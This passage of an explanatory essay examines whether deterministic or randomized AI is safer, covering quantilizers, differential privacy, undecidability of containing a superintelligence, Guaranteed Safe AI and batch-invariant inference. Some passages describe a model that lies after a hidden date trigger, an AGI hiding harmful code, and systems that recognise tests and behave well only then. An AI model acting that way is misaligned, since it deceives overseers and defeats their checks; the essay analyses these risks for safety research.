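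A fast deterministic test would imply circuit lower bounds, which show that certain problems need large circuits. Aaronson and van Melkebeek (2011) give a simpler proof of this in *On Circuit Lower Bounds from Derandomization*. Theorists have found such bounds very hard to prove, which helps explain why they have not established derandomization in general, even though they believe in it.

Theorists made rapid progress in 2026, partly with AI, in replacing randomized algorithms with deterministic ones. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports a solution to a problem from the 1980s. Given a list of the jobs each worker can do, the task is to assign every worker a different job from their list. Theorists already had a method that was very fast on many processors working in parallel, but it needed random bits. Five researchers found a deterministic method that is also very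 fast in parallel.

In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic algorithm for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as cables linking towns. Its running time is proportional to the size of the input, which only a randomized algorithm had achieved before. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas. An internal OpenAI model proved that randomness doesn't let algorithms with very little memory solve more problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists this result as L = RL = BPL, where L is the set of problems that a deterministic program can solve using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and RL and BPL are its randomized counterparts.

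The general question appears to be open. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's proof that the permanent, an algebraic function, needs circuits of more than polynomial size. This is a major lower bound, but it applies to circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow notes that these may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and he still describes identity testing as a problem with a fast randomized solution.

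Other AI results have made computer scientists less confident about which problems are hard. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles. This is a reason not to treat the assumptions behind derandomization as settled, although it doesn't refute them.

Even a proof that P equals BPP might change little in practice. A polynomial-time deterministic test for prime numbers has existed since 2002, but engineers still generally use randomized tests for large numbers because they are faster. An AGI limited to deterministic algorithms could run these randomized tests with pseudo-random numbers. It would lose the proof that the tests work with high probability on every input, but this would probably make no practical difference.

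### Limiting an agent by making it choose at random

Randomness can also reduce the damage from a badly specified goal. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, introduces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Taylor starts from an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. If its task is to make money on the stock market, it may cause a crash, because the score counts only profit.

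Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as that of human traders. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, each in proportion to its base probability. If *q* is 1%, it chooses from the best 1% of what traders ordinarily do.

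The safety guarantee follows in two steps:

1. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/*q*, and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. An action with ordinary probability *p* therefore has a probability of at most *p*/*q*.
2. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does. If no harm is negative, the sum can grow by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

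Suppose an ordinary trade has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. With *q* = 1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. An agent that maximises profit might cause a crash every time, if that is the most profitable action. The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, because the proof applies to any kind of harm.

A deterministic agent can hardly ever give this guarantee. To cover every possible kind of harm, the guarantee must include harm that only one action causes, so the agent must not take any action with more than 1/*q* times its probability in ordinary behaviour. A deterministic agent takes its chosen action with probability 1, so with *q* = 1%, it could choose only actions that people take at least 1% of the time. If an action is an entire e-mail or a long sequence of trades, there may be no actions that common.

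Engineers can get a similar guarantee without ranking every action. A program can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. It can take a dangerous action only if that action is among the 100, so the action is at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If a quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 risk of causing a crash with each trade and makes 10,000 trades a day, its designers can guarantee only that it will cause no more than one crash a day on average. The guarantee also assumes that an action does the same harm when a program takes it as when a person does. A million copies of a program could start a panic by each selling a block of shares that one trader might sell harmlessly.

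Quantilizers are also less capable. To find a strategy that only one human attempt in a billion would produce, designers would need a *q* of about one in a billion. If the ordinary risk were one in a million, the upper bound on the risk would be 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that need only somewhat better than ordinary performance. They offer much less protection when an AGI must do things people have almost no chance of doing.

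### Randomness that protects privacy

Differential privacy, another guarantee that depends on randomness, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a study's published results. If two databases differ in only one person's record, the probability of any result from one must be at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user answers "yes" with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If 40% of a large group answer "yes", the researchers can still estimate that about 30% have taken drugs, but no single answer proves much.

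A deterministic program can't provide ε-differential privacy unless it ignores the data. If changing one person's record changes the output, some result has probability 1 with one record and 0 with the other, and no finite ε is large enough to allow that difference. Adding a fixed number to the published result would not help, because anyone who knew the number could subtract it.

### Predictability and secret seeds

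Some people who work on AI safety distrust randomness as a general method. They think security depends on engineers understanding how a system behaves, so unexpected behaviour is a sign that the engineers are wrong about the system. They compare this with computer security, where an unexplained crash may be a sign of a weakness that an attacker can use.

This view allows narrow exceptions. An operating system may load programs at random memory addresses so that an attacker can't rely on an instruction being in a particular place. Engineers choose the range of possible addresses, and the program does the same thing wherever it is loaded. Cryptographic keys are random too, but the method that uses them is fixed and public.

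Designers of quantilizers and differentially private algorithms choose a probability distribution and prove how far it limits a particular danger. An AI system that behaves erratically doesn't gain this benefit merely by being hard to predict. For example, an agent that shuts down safely only when a coin lands heads is less controllable than one that always shuts down on command.

These exceptions seldom need quantum hardware, since a cryptographic generator with a secret seed is usually enough. If the seed is 128 bits long, an attacker testing a trillion seeds a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

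A system with a fixed seed has to use a new part of the random sequence for each decision. If a museum restarted its generator with the same seed every night, the guard would always go to the same room and the burglar would soon notice. A quantilizer that reused one draw could repeat the same harmful action, although its average risk over all possible seeds would be unchanged.

The generator also has to withstand the attacker's methods. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms found with AI to break some cryptosystems now in use. These algorithms need not break the generators, which often rely on different mathematics from digital signatures. But the generators' security is also unproven, so engineers should be able to replace them.

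## Theorems on whether a restricted system can be checked in advance

Supporters of deterministic AI hope that engineers could check such a system before switching it on. Yampolskiy calls the control of deterministic systems "theoretically solvable", but he says this in a parenthesis about narrow AI and gives no proof. The rest of his paper concerns a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he argues people could never fully control.

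Yampolskiy's example of an easy case is a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never changes. Determinism makes such a program easier to check. If it moves second and always answers a position in the same way, a checker only has to try the opponent's possible sequences of moves, of which there are at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945. If the program might make any legal move at random, the checker has to consider all 255,168 possible games. A computer can do either check in moments. But no method of checking works for all programs, even if the programs are deterministic.

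### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the problem of telling whether a program will ever stop, and it can be hard even for a short program. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Working out whether it stops means settling a conjecture that Christian Goldbach put forward in 1742.

The usual proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program runs as follows:

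1. Suppose that a program *H* can always tell whether any program will stop on any input.
2. A programmer could then write a program *D* that reads the text of another program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. *D* then does the opposite. If *H* answers "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop, and if *H* answers "never stops", *D* stops.
3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* answers that *D* stops, *D* runs forever. If *H* answers that *D* never stops, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

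In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program has it. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a customer's password. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

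Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print the password. Take a program that never prints it, and add an instruction at the end to do so. The new program prints the password only if the original one finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether the original finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

These proofs don't involve chance, and *D* is a deterministic program, so determinism alone does not make a system checkable. A program that makes random choices can still be checkable. For example, one that tosses a coin ten times and then stops has only 1,024 possible runs for each input, and a checker can go through them all.

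### Whether a guard could contain a dangerous AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It considers a perfect checking program, which lets an AI program run if it will not harm people and blocks it otherwise. The proof takes an arbitrary calculation and adds a final step that harms people. To judge the combined program, the checking program would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes. The researchers assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

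The theorem rules out a guard that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not one that is too cautious. A cautious guard could admit only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness, and so turn away some harmless ones. A guard can also sometimes work without predicting what a program will do. In the proof, the harm is a separate instruction, so a monitor could let the calculation run and block that instruction if the program reached it. This is harder in real life, where harm may come from many steps that each look innocent.

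Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict some programs. They think formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets stated requirements, works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would, in their view, need more freedom. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what is useful and does not follow from their theorem.

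Busy beavers, Turing machines that print as many symbols as possible before stopping, illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether a program will ever stop. One machine with only six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps and then stops. About 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it until an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve particular cases without a general method, although this one took decades and involved machines far simpler than any AI system.

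*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The theorems do not support a claim this strong. For example, a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its behavior is still easy to predict when it runs a calculator program.

### Finite hardware and systems that rewrite themselves

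Turing's machine has an endless tape, but a real computer has limited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps. Once it repeats a state, it will repeat the same loop forever. With 10 bits, a checker would need to watch at most 1,024 steps to find out whether the computer stops. A machine that made random choices might leave the loop on a later pass, so the checker would have to follow every branch.

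This solves the halting problem for real computers in theory, but rarely in practice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. They suggest a more manageable limit of 2⁸⁰ states.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even if AI systems run only on finite computers, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system would be safe on every such computer, however large. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the matter for any one fixed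 computer. The search might still take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to go through.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that even a safety guarantee limited to one data centre must cover whatever the AGI there turns into, because it may rewrite itself. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next change will affect its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same safety status after the next change is a property that some programs have and others lack.

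A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate of safety, although Gumbau Mezquita infers that it cannot. Suppose the program in a water heater keeps rewriting the part that decides when to heat, but cannot alter a separate switch that cuts the power whenever the water is above 60°C. The heater's behaviour may keep changing forever, but a short proof shows that it never heats water above 60°C. The theorem doesn't apply to this heater, because no change that it can make to itself is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita allows for restrictions of this kind, but points out that they reduce the capacity for self-improvement.

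The paper also argues that a second AGI could not supply the missing guarantee. A weaker supervisor might overlook something, and an equally capable one would need its own supervisor. Engineers could avoid this regress by requiring the AGI to prove that each change it makes is safe. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so an ordinary program could check these proofs. But the AGI would have to give up any safe change whose proof was too long or too hard to find.

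### Building a system that people can check

The theorems concern methods that must work for every program, but engineers can choose which program to build. For example, they can use a programming language where every loop repeats a fixed number of times. Every program in such a language stops, so they don't need to solve the halting problem.

Melo and colleagues propose that designers choose AI systems this way. They would require the system to stop after a limited number of steps, build it from verified parts and filter its outputs.

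A step limit need not reduce capability much. A typical neural network already runs within one for a single calculation, because it performs a fixed number of operations. A limit of a trillion trillion steps would rule out only tasks that need more steps than that.

To build from verified parts, designers start with a small set of components that have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This is easy for halting, since two programs that each halt will also halt if one runs after the other. Safety doesn't always carry over. A program that looks up customers' addresses may be harmless, and so may one that publishes text on a website, but together they could publish those addresses. Designers therefore have to prove that each way of combining the parts is safe too.

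The filter uses what Melo and colleagues call a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts, such as a polite refusal. In one of their examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. It may produce impossible values such as 1.3, so the designers add a step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. The final output lies between 0 and 1 for every picture, even if the network is inaccurate.

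This guarantee does not require the network to be deterministic, because the filter examines each answer before it leaves the system, even if the network draws its answers at random. The filter has to be reliable and finish in a limited time, but the network only has to finish. Engineers who want this kind of guarantee can therefore restrict the filter and let the network sample.

### Agents that run in a loop

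The program that runs a language model generates tokens one at a time until the model produces an end marker. The marker might never come, so engineers also set a maximum number of tokens. An AI agent adds another loop around this one. The program carries out the action in the model's output, gives the model the result and runs it again. Even if every answer is finite, the agent may never stop.

The outer loop also weakens the filter. A judge that examines one answer at a time might approve each of 10,000 polite e-mails without noticing that they all go to the same person. A judge that waits for the agent's complete output will have nothing to examine if the agent never stops.

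Melo and colleagues compare an agent with no time limit to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until it floods the house. They suggest a counter that covers the whole agent and forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. A counter outside the agent's control is safer, because it makes the agent stop instead of only giving it a reason to.

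Some systems, however, should not stop. A self-driving car that reached its step limit on a motorway would be dangerous. Systems that run forever can also be verified. Engineers can prove that a set of traffic lights never shows green in both directions by checking each of its few states and the changes between them. An agent needs a judge that checks every action before it happens and keeps a record of enough of the earlier ones. The halting rule is one way to make a system checkable, but many safety requirements do not need a rule that strict.

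Defining the judge is harder, and Melo and colleagues call it the main difficulty in practice. A programmer can write the rule "between 0 and 1" in one line, but a judge of medical advice would have to predict whether the advice would hurt a particular patient, which depends on the patient's other illnesses and how they use the advice. Companies have trained AI filters to recognise harmful outputs, but these filters learn from examples, and nobody has proved that they are always right. If the judge is wrong, the system will reliably produce outputs that satisfy a bad rule.

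### How many cases there are

If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length, a checker can in principle try every input. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer could test in 72 minutes at a million a second. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10¹¹⁰ of them.

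Determinism reduces the number of cases to check, but not enough to make checking them all feasible. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one answer, so there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases. If the model samples, a 1,000-token answer could be almost any sequence of tokens, so there are up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of prompt and answer.

A proof can cover every case without testing each one, as with the proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Many neural networks divide their possible inputs into regions and apply a linear formula within each, so Melo and colleagues suggest checking a whole region at a time. A large network may still have far too many regions to check.

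*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that even estimating how many mistakes a model will make on forbidden requests can take too long, and that this hinders attackers as well as testers. The proof supports this conclusion only if a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to provide the kind of evidence that people expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Their approach has three parts:

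- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose a factory's specification is that the chance of a robot arm hitting anyone during an eight-hour shift must be below 10 in a million. In the world model, people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a working sensor detects anyone who comes within 1.5 metres of the arm's reach, and the arm then stops within half a second. The modelled chance of the sensor failing is at most one in a million in any hour. A person can cover at most 1 metre in half a second, so the arm can hit someone only if the sensor fails. The verifier can therefore prove that the risk is at most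 8 in a million per shift, which meets the specification.

The world model assigns a probability to sensor failure but not to where people walk. It only sets limits on what people can do, and the proof has to cover every behaviour within those limits, including that of someone trying to get hit. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism, meaning a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. Appel and Kosoy's household robot deals with unpredictable people in a similar way. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on whether human behaviour is random, and it doesn't require a detailed model of anyone's mind.

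The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If someone runs towards the arm at 4 metres per second, they cover 2 metres before it stops, and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. For a million steps, the guaranteed chance falls to about 37%. They therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup if the world stops matching the model.

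Guaranteed Safe AI needs precise rules for the verifier, but it does not need the deterministic or fixed-rule restriction on the AI system. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, and it can make random choices. The verifier may check each output instead of checking the whole system in advance.

### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI, and progress since 2024

One objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because an AI system could do great damage by understanding one flaw in a bank's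 software, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way it might do damage.

Writing the specification is also hard. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but the system might then reduce complaints by making it difficult to complain. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a precise statement of what the system should do.

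Narrower guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. The paper suggests DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Even these need secure hardware, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their chips.

Another obstacle is that proving even simple properties of software has required a great deal of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems to find the proofs, and expected AI to become good at it. The mathematical results of 2026 support that expectation. People would not have to trust these systems, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm that a proof is valid. But someone still has to state correctly what the software should do, since a valid proof that a banking program never loses a payment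 does not rule out that it can pay the wrong person.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop these methods. Ordinary practice offers much weaker assurance. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme close to what industry does in 2026, in which developers test a system to a statistical standard such as 99.9% confidence, let it change and then test it again.

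### Using an AGI to write ordinary software

*A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes keeping AGI out of direct control of critical systems. The AGI would instead write deterministic algorithms, which people would test, and verify where possible, before deciding whether to use them. For example, a city might ask an AGI with no connection to its traffic lights to write a better program for controlling them. Engineers would prove that the program never shows green in both directions and try it in a simulation, and the council would then vote on whether to install it.

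Rivelli wants the AGI to write code in small modules that people can test separately, with comments explaining the purpose of each. Rivelli acknowledges that a deterministic algorithm can still be unpredictable, because the only way to find out what some simple programs will do is to run them. Rivelli would prefer algorithms that engineers can prove don't have this problem, and would monitor the rest while they run.

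An AGI might also hide something harmful in the code. Rivelli hopes to reduce this risk by training the AGI mainly on science and engineering and giving it no power to act, but accepts that this cannot guarantee safety against a deceptive AGI. A formal proof gives stronger protection because it does not depend on the intentions of whoever wrote the code. But it protects only against what the specification covers, so the traffic program might never cause a collision and still delay ambulances.

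Most of the benefits that Rivelli attributes to determinism come from using a fixed program that people can read and test. A large neural network with greedy decoding is also deterministic, but nobody can read it this way. Conversely, engineers can prove that quicksort always sorts a list correctly even if it picks its dividing items at random.

The proposal could make AGI much less capable in some fields. Rivelli concedes that fixed algorithms may be too rigid for problems such as managing an economy, and that algorithms flexible enough for such problems might be too complicated for people to understand. Engineers might then have to return to neural networks. Rivelli would therefore reserve the method for systems where reliability matters most, and combine fixed algorithms with learned components elsewhere.

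### What tests can establish

Most AI systems have no formal proof of safety, so developers rely on tests. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests can never show that a language model is aligned with human values. He compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then starts lying. Until then, both give the same answers, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. The same problem arises with any trigger the testers have not tried.

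Determinism does not solve this problem. It guarantees the same output for the same input, but the date is part of the input, so a deterministic program can contain an instruction to behave differently after a certain date. Testers could set the system's clock forward, but they would have to guess that the date was the trigger. If the trigger were a long secret password, they would almost certainly never find it.

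Determinism does remove the need to test the same prompt repeatedly under the same conditions. To be 95% confident that a stochastic system fails on a prompt less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. A deterministic system needs only one run, but that run guarantees nothing about other prompts.

Arvan's argument would also apply to a bridge, since no test can rule out that steel will lose its strength next January. Engineers trust bridges because they understand why steel holds. An AI system is a harder case, because it may recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could detect features that appear only in tests, and that its surroundings can change after the tests end. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road with them.

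But Arvan goes too far in claiming that studying a model's inner workings faces the same limit as testing it. A reviewer who finds the instruction "after 1 January, lie" in a program's code knows before that date what the program will do. A proof can also cover future dates, just as the proof about the cat detector covers pictures that nobody has taken yet. Such an instruction is easier to find in a readable program, which is an advantage of the fixed-rule restriction that determinism alone does not provide. In a large neural network, the same instruction could be spread across billions of numbers, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to find it.

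## Experiments on language models made to repeat the same answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. In 2025 engineers found the cause of most of this variation and built software that removes it. Other researchers object that making a model always give the same answer hides both its abilities and its dangers.

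### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The variation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100 at every step, because 100.4 rounds to 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, whose sum, 100.8, rounds to 101.

The operations that a language model uses to generate text hardly ever depend on which part of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Many engineers had assumed that a GPU, which does thousands of additions at once, combines them in whatever order they finish. Horace He tested this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result was identical to the last bit.

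A language model's answer to the same request can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the work in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors adding rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, each processor adds two of the numbers and the machine then combines the results. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right. If every sum is rounded to a whole number, the row 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 would come to 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

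Real models keep more digits than this, and rounding differences usually don't change the text, but they can when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS*, a model completing a list of ingredients gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. A rounding difference can put "butter" ahead. The model then continues from its own text, so the rest of the recipe may change too.

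The server is still deterministic if everybody's requests count as part of its input. But each user knows only their own prompt, so the server's answers can seem random to them.

### One prompt, 80 answers

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later near-ties between possible next tokens split the answers further.

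Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference is harmless. The variation can be serious on tests with right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible results from repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings.

The remedy is to make every operation add its numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. This is hardest for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The software might split 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 to use four processors, but split them differently to use more or fewer. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 tokens make three full groups and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

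### What exact repetition costs

A server that always adds in the same order can't use the fastest order for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown with a smaller model on one GPU. An ordinary server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary server took.

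Figures from 2026 for how much determinism slows language models vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic routines add about 1.8% to the time a model takes to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, reduced a server's output by up to 74%. In one test with 32 simultaneous requests, generating one more token for each took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds in this mode. The two teams used different software and workloads, and the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up.

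Making one user's answers repeatable may also slow down the service for others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because all 11 shared a batch, they all had to go through the slower routines, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and checking. Its method generates text the fast way, then checks the requests that need repeatability and redoes any part that doesn't match.

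Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slow routines by keeping the batch the same size. Their system processes each new prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 requests, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. When the batch size is fixed, most standard routines give a request the same result at any position in the batch, so the other requests no longer affect the result. The step that took 88.4 milliseconds now takes 32.6. This works well on a busy server, but a server with a single user would use nearly all its computation on dummy tokens.

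### Whether the deterministic modes work

Besides varying the batch size, server software may read a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, give identical results under these conditions, by comparing the raw scores that a model assigns to every possible next token.

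With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching results in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations produced every kind of mismatch the researchers tested for. Under vLLM's mode, none of the 90 comparisons between differently divided prompts matched. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, and the researchers don't think it is necessarily a bug. But an engineer who needs exact repetition should test for it with the model they plan to use instead of relying on the name of a setting.

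Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof shows that the engine's scheduling and storage never affect a request's scores. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, covers 14,000 lines of engine code, and assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. The engine generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than an ordinary server.

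Even this guarantee covers only one model on one set-up, since a different type of GPU may round differently. It also doesn't ensure that the output is good. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine would be deterministic even if it gave every token a score of zero, whatever the prompt.

### A benefit in training

Exact repetition can also make reinforcement learning more stable. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The software that generates the attempts and the training software each calculate the probability of every attempt, but they round differently. As a result, the model that produces the attempts differs slightly from the one being adjusted.

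Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. In one run, the trainer did not correct for the mismatch between its probabilities and the generator's, and the model's reward collapsed partway through. In another, the trainer corrected for the mismatch by weighting each attempt, and training went smoothly. For example, an attempt would count 1.1 times if the trainer gave it a probability of 33% and the generator had given it 30%. Training also went smoothly in a run without weighting in which the trainer's and generator's probabilities were identical to the last bit.

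Exact repetition and an approximate correction both prevented the collapse. Each was run only once, so the experiment can't show which is better. It does show that small rounding differences can ruin a training run, which gives developers a reason to control them. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant routines into the training software for its DeepSeek-V4 model.

Reinforcement learning also needs variety, because if a model made the same attempt at a problem every time, the trainer would have no better or worse attempts to compare it with. Exact repetition is still useful here, even though the model draws its tokens at random.

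### Identical text, stable odds and stable meaning

*Stochastic CHAOS* is largely a reply to Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers accept that engineers need exact repetition for some purposes, including debugging and the kind of training just described. They object to making it the normal way to run and test language models, and they distinguish three standards that people tend to confuse:

- bitwise determinism: the same prompt always produces exactly the same text;
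- distributional reproducibility: individual answers may differ, but each kind of answer appears about as often as before;
- semantic stability: the wording may differ, but the meaning stays the same.

Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a coat. Under bitwise determinism, it might always reply "You have 30 days." Under distributional reproducibility, it might say 30 days in 95% of its answers both this week and next, and ask for the date of purchase in the rest. Under semantic stability, it would say 30 days in every answer, but the wording could vary.

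A bitwise-deterministic system can still contradict itself. The chatbot might always answer "30 days" to "How long do I have to return a coat?" and always answer "14 days" to "What is the deadline for returning a coat?" Repeating either question would never reveal the contradiction. Most customers would rather have consistent information than identical wording, so the researchers are right that bitwise determinism is a poor measure of reliability.

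### Comparing one answer with many

The researchers also argue that greedy decoding makes models look less capable than they are. The paper names real models and tests, but it is unclear how many of its numbers came from running them. The caption to the reasoning results refers to "simulated values", the safety table describes what happened "in our simulations", and one of the charts of emergent abilities is labelled "Placeholder".

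Researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude, on four standard benchmarks of language understanding. They reworded the questions and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. GPT-4o kept 75% to 84% with greedy decoding. It kept 87% to 93% when it answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and the researchers used the most common answer. Greedy decoding did slightly better in a few cases, such as when Vicuna-7B judged whether a sentence was positive or negative.

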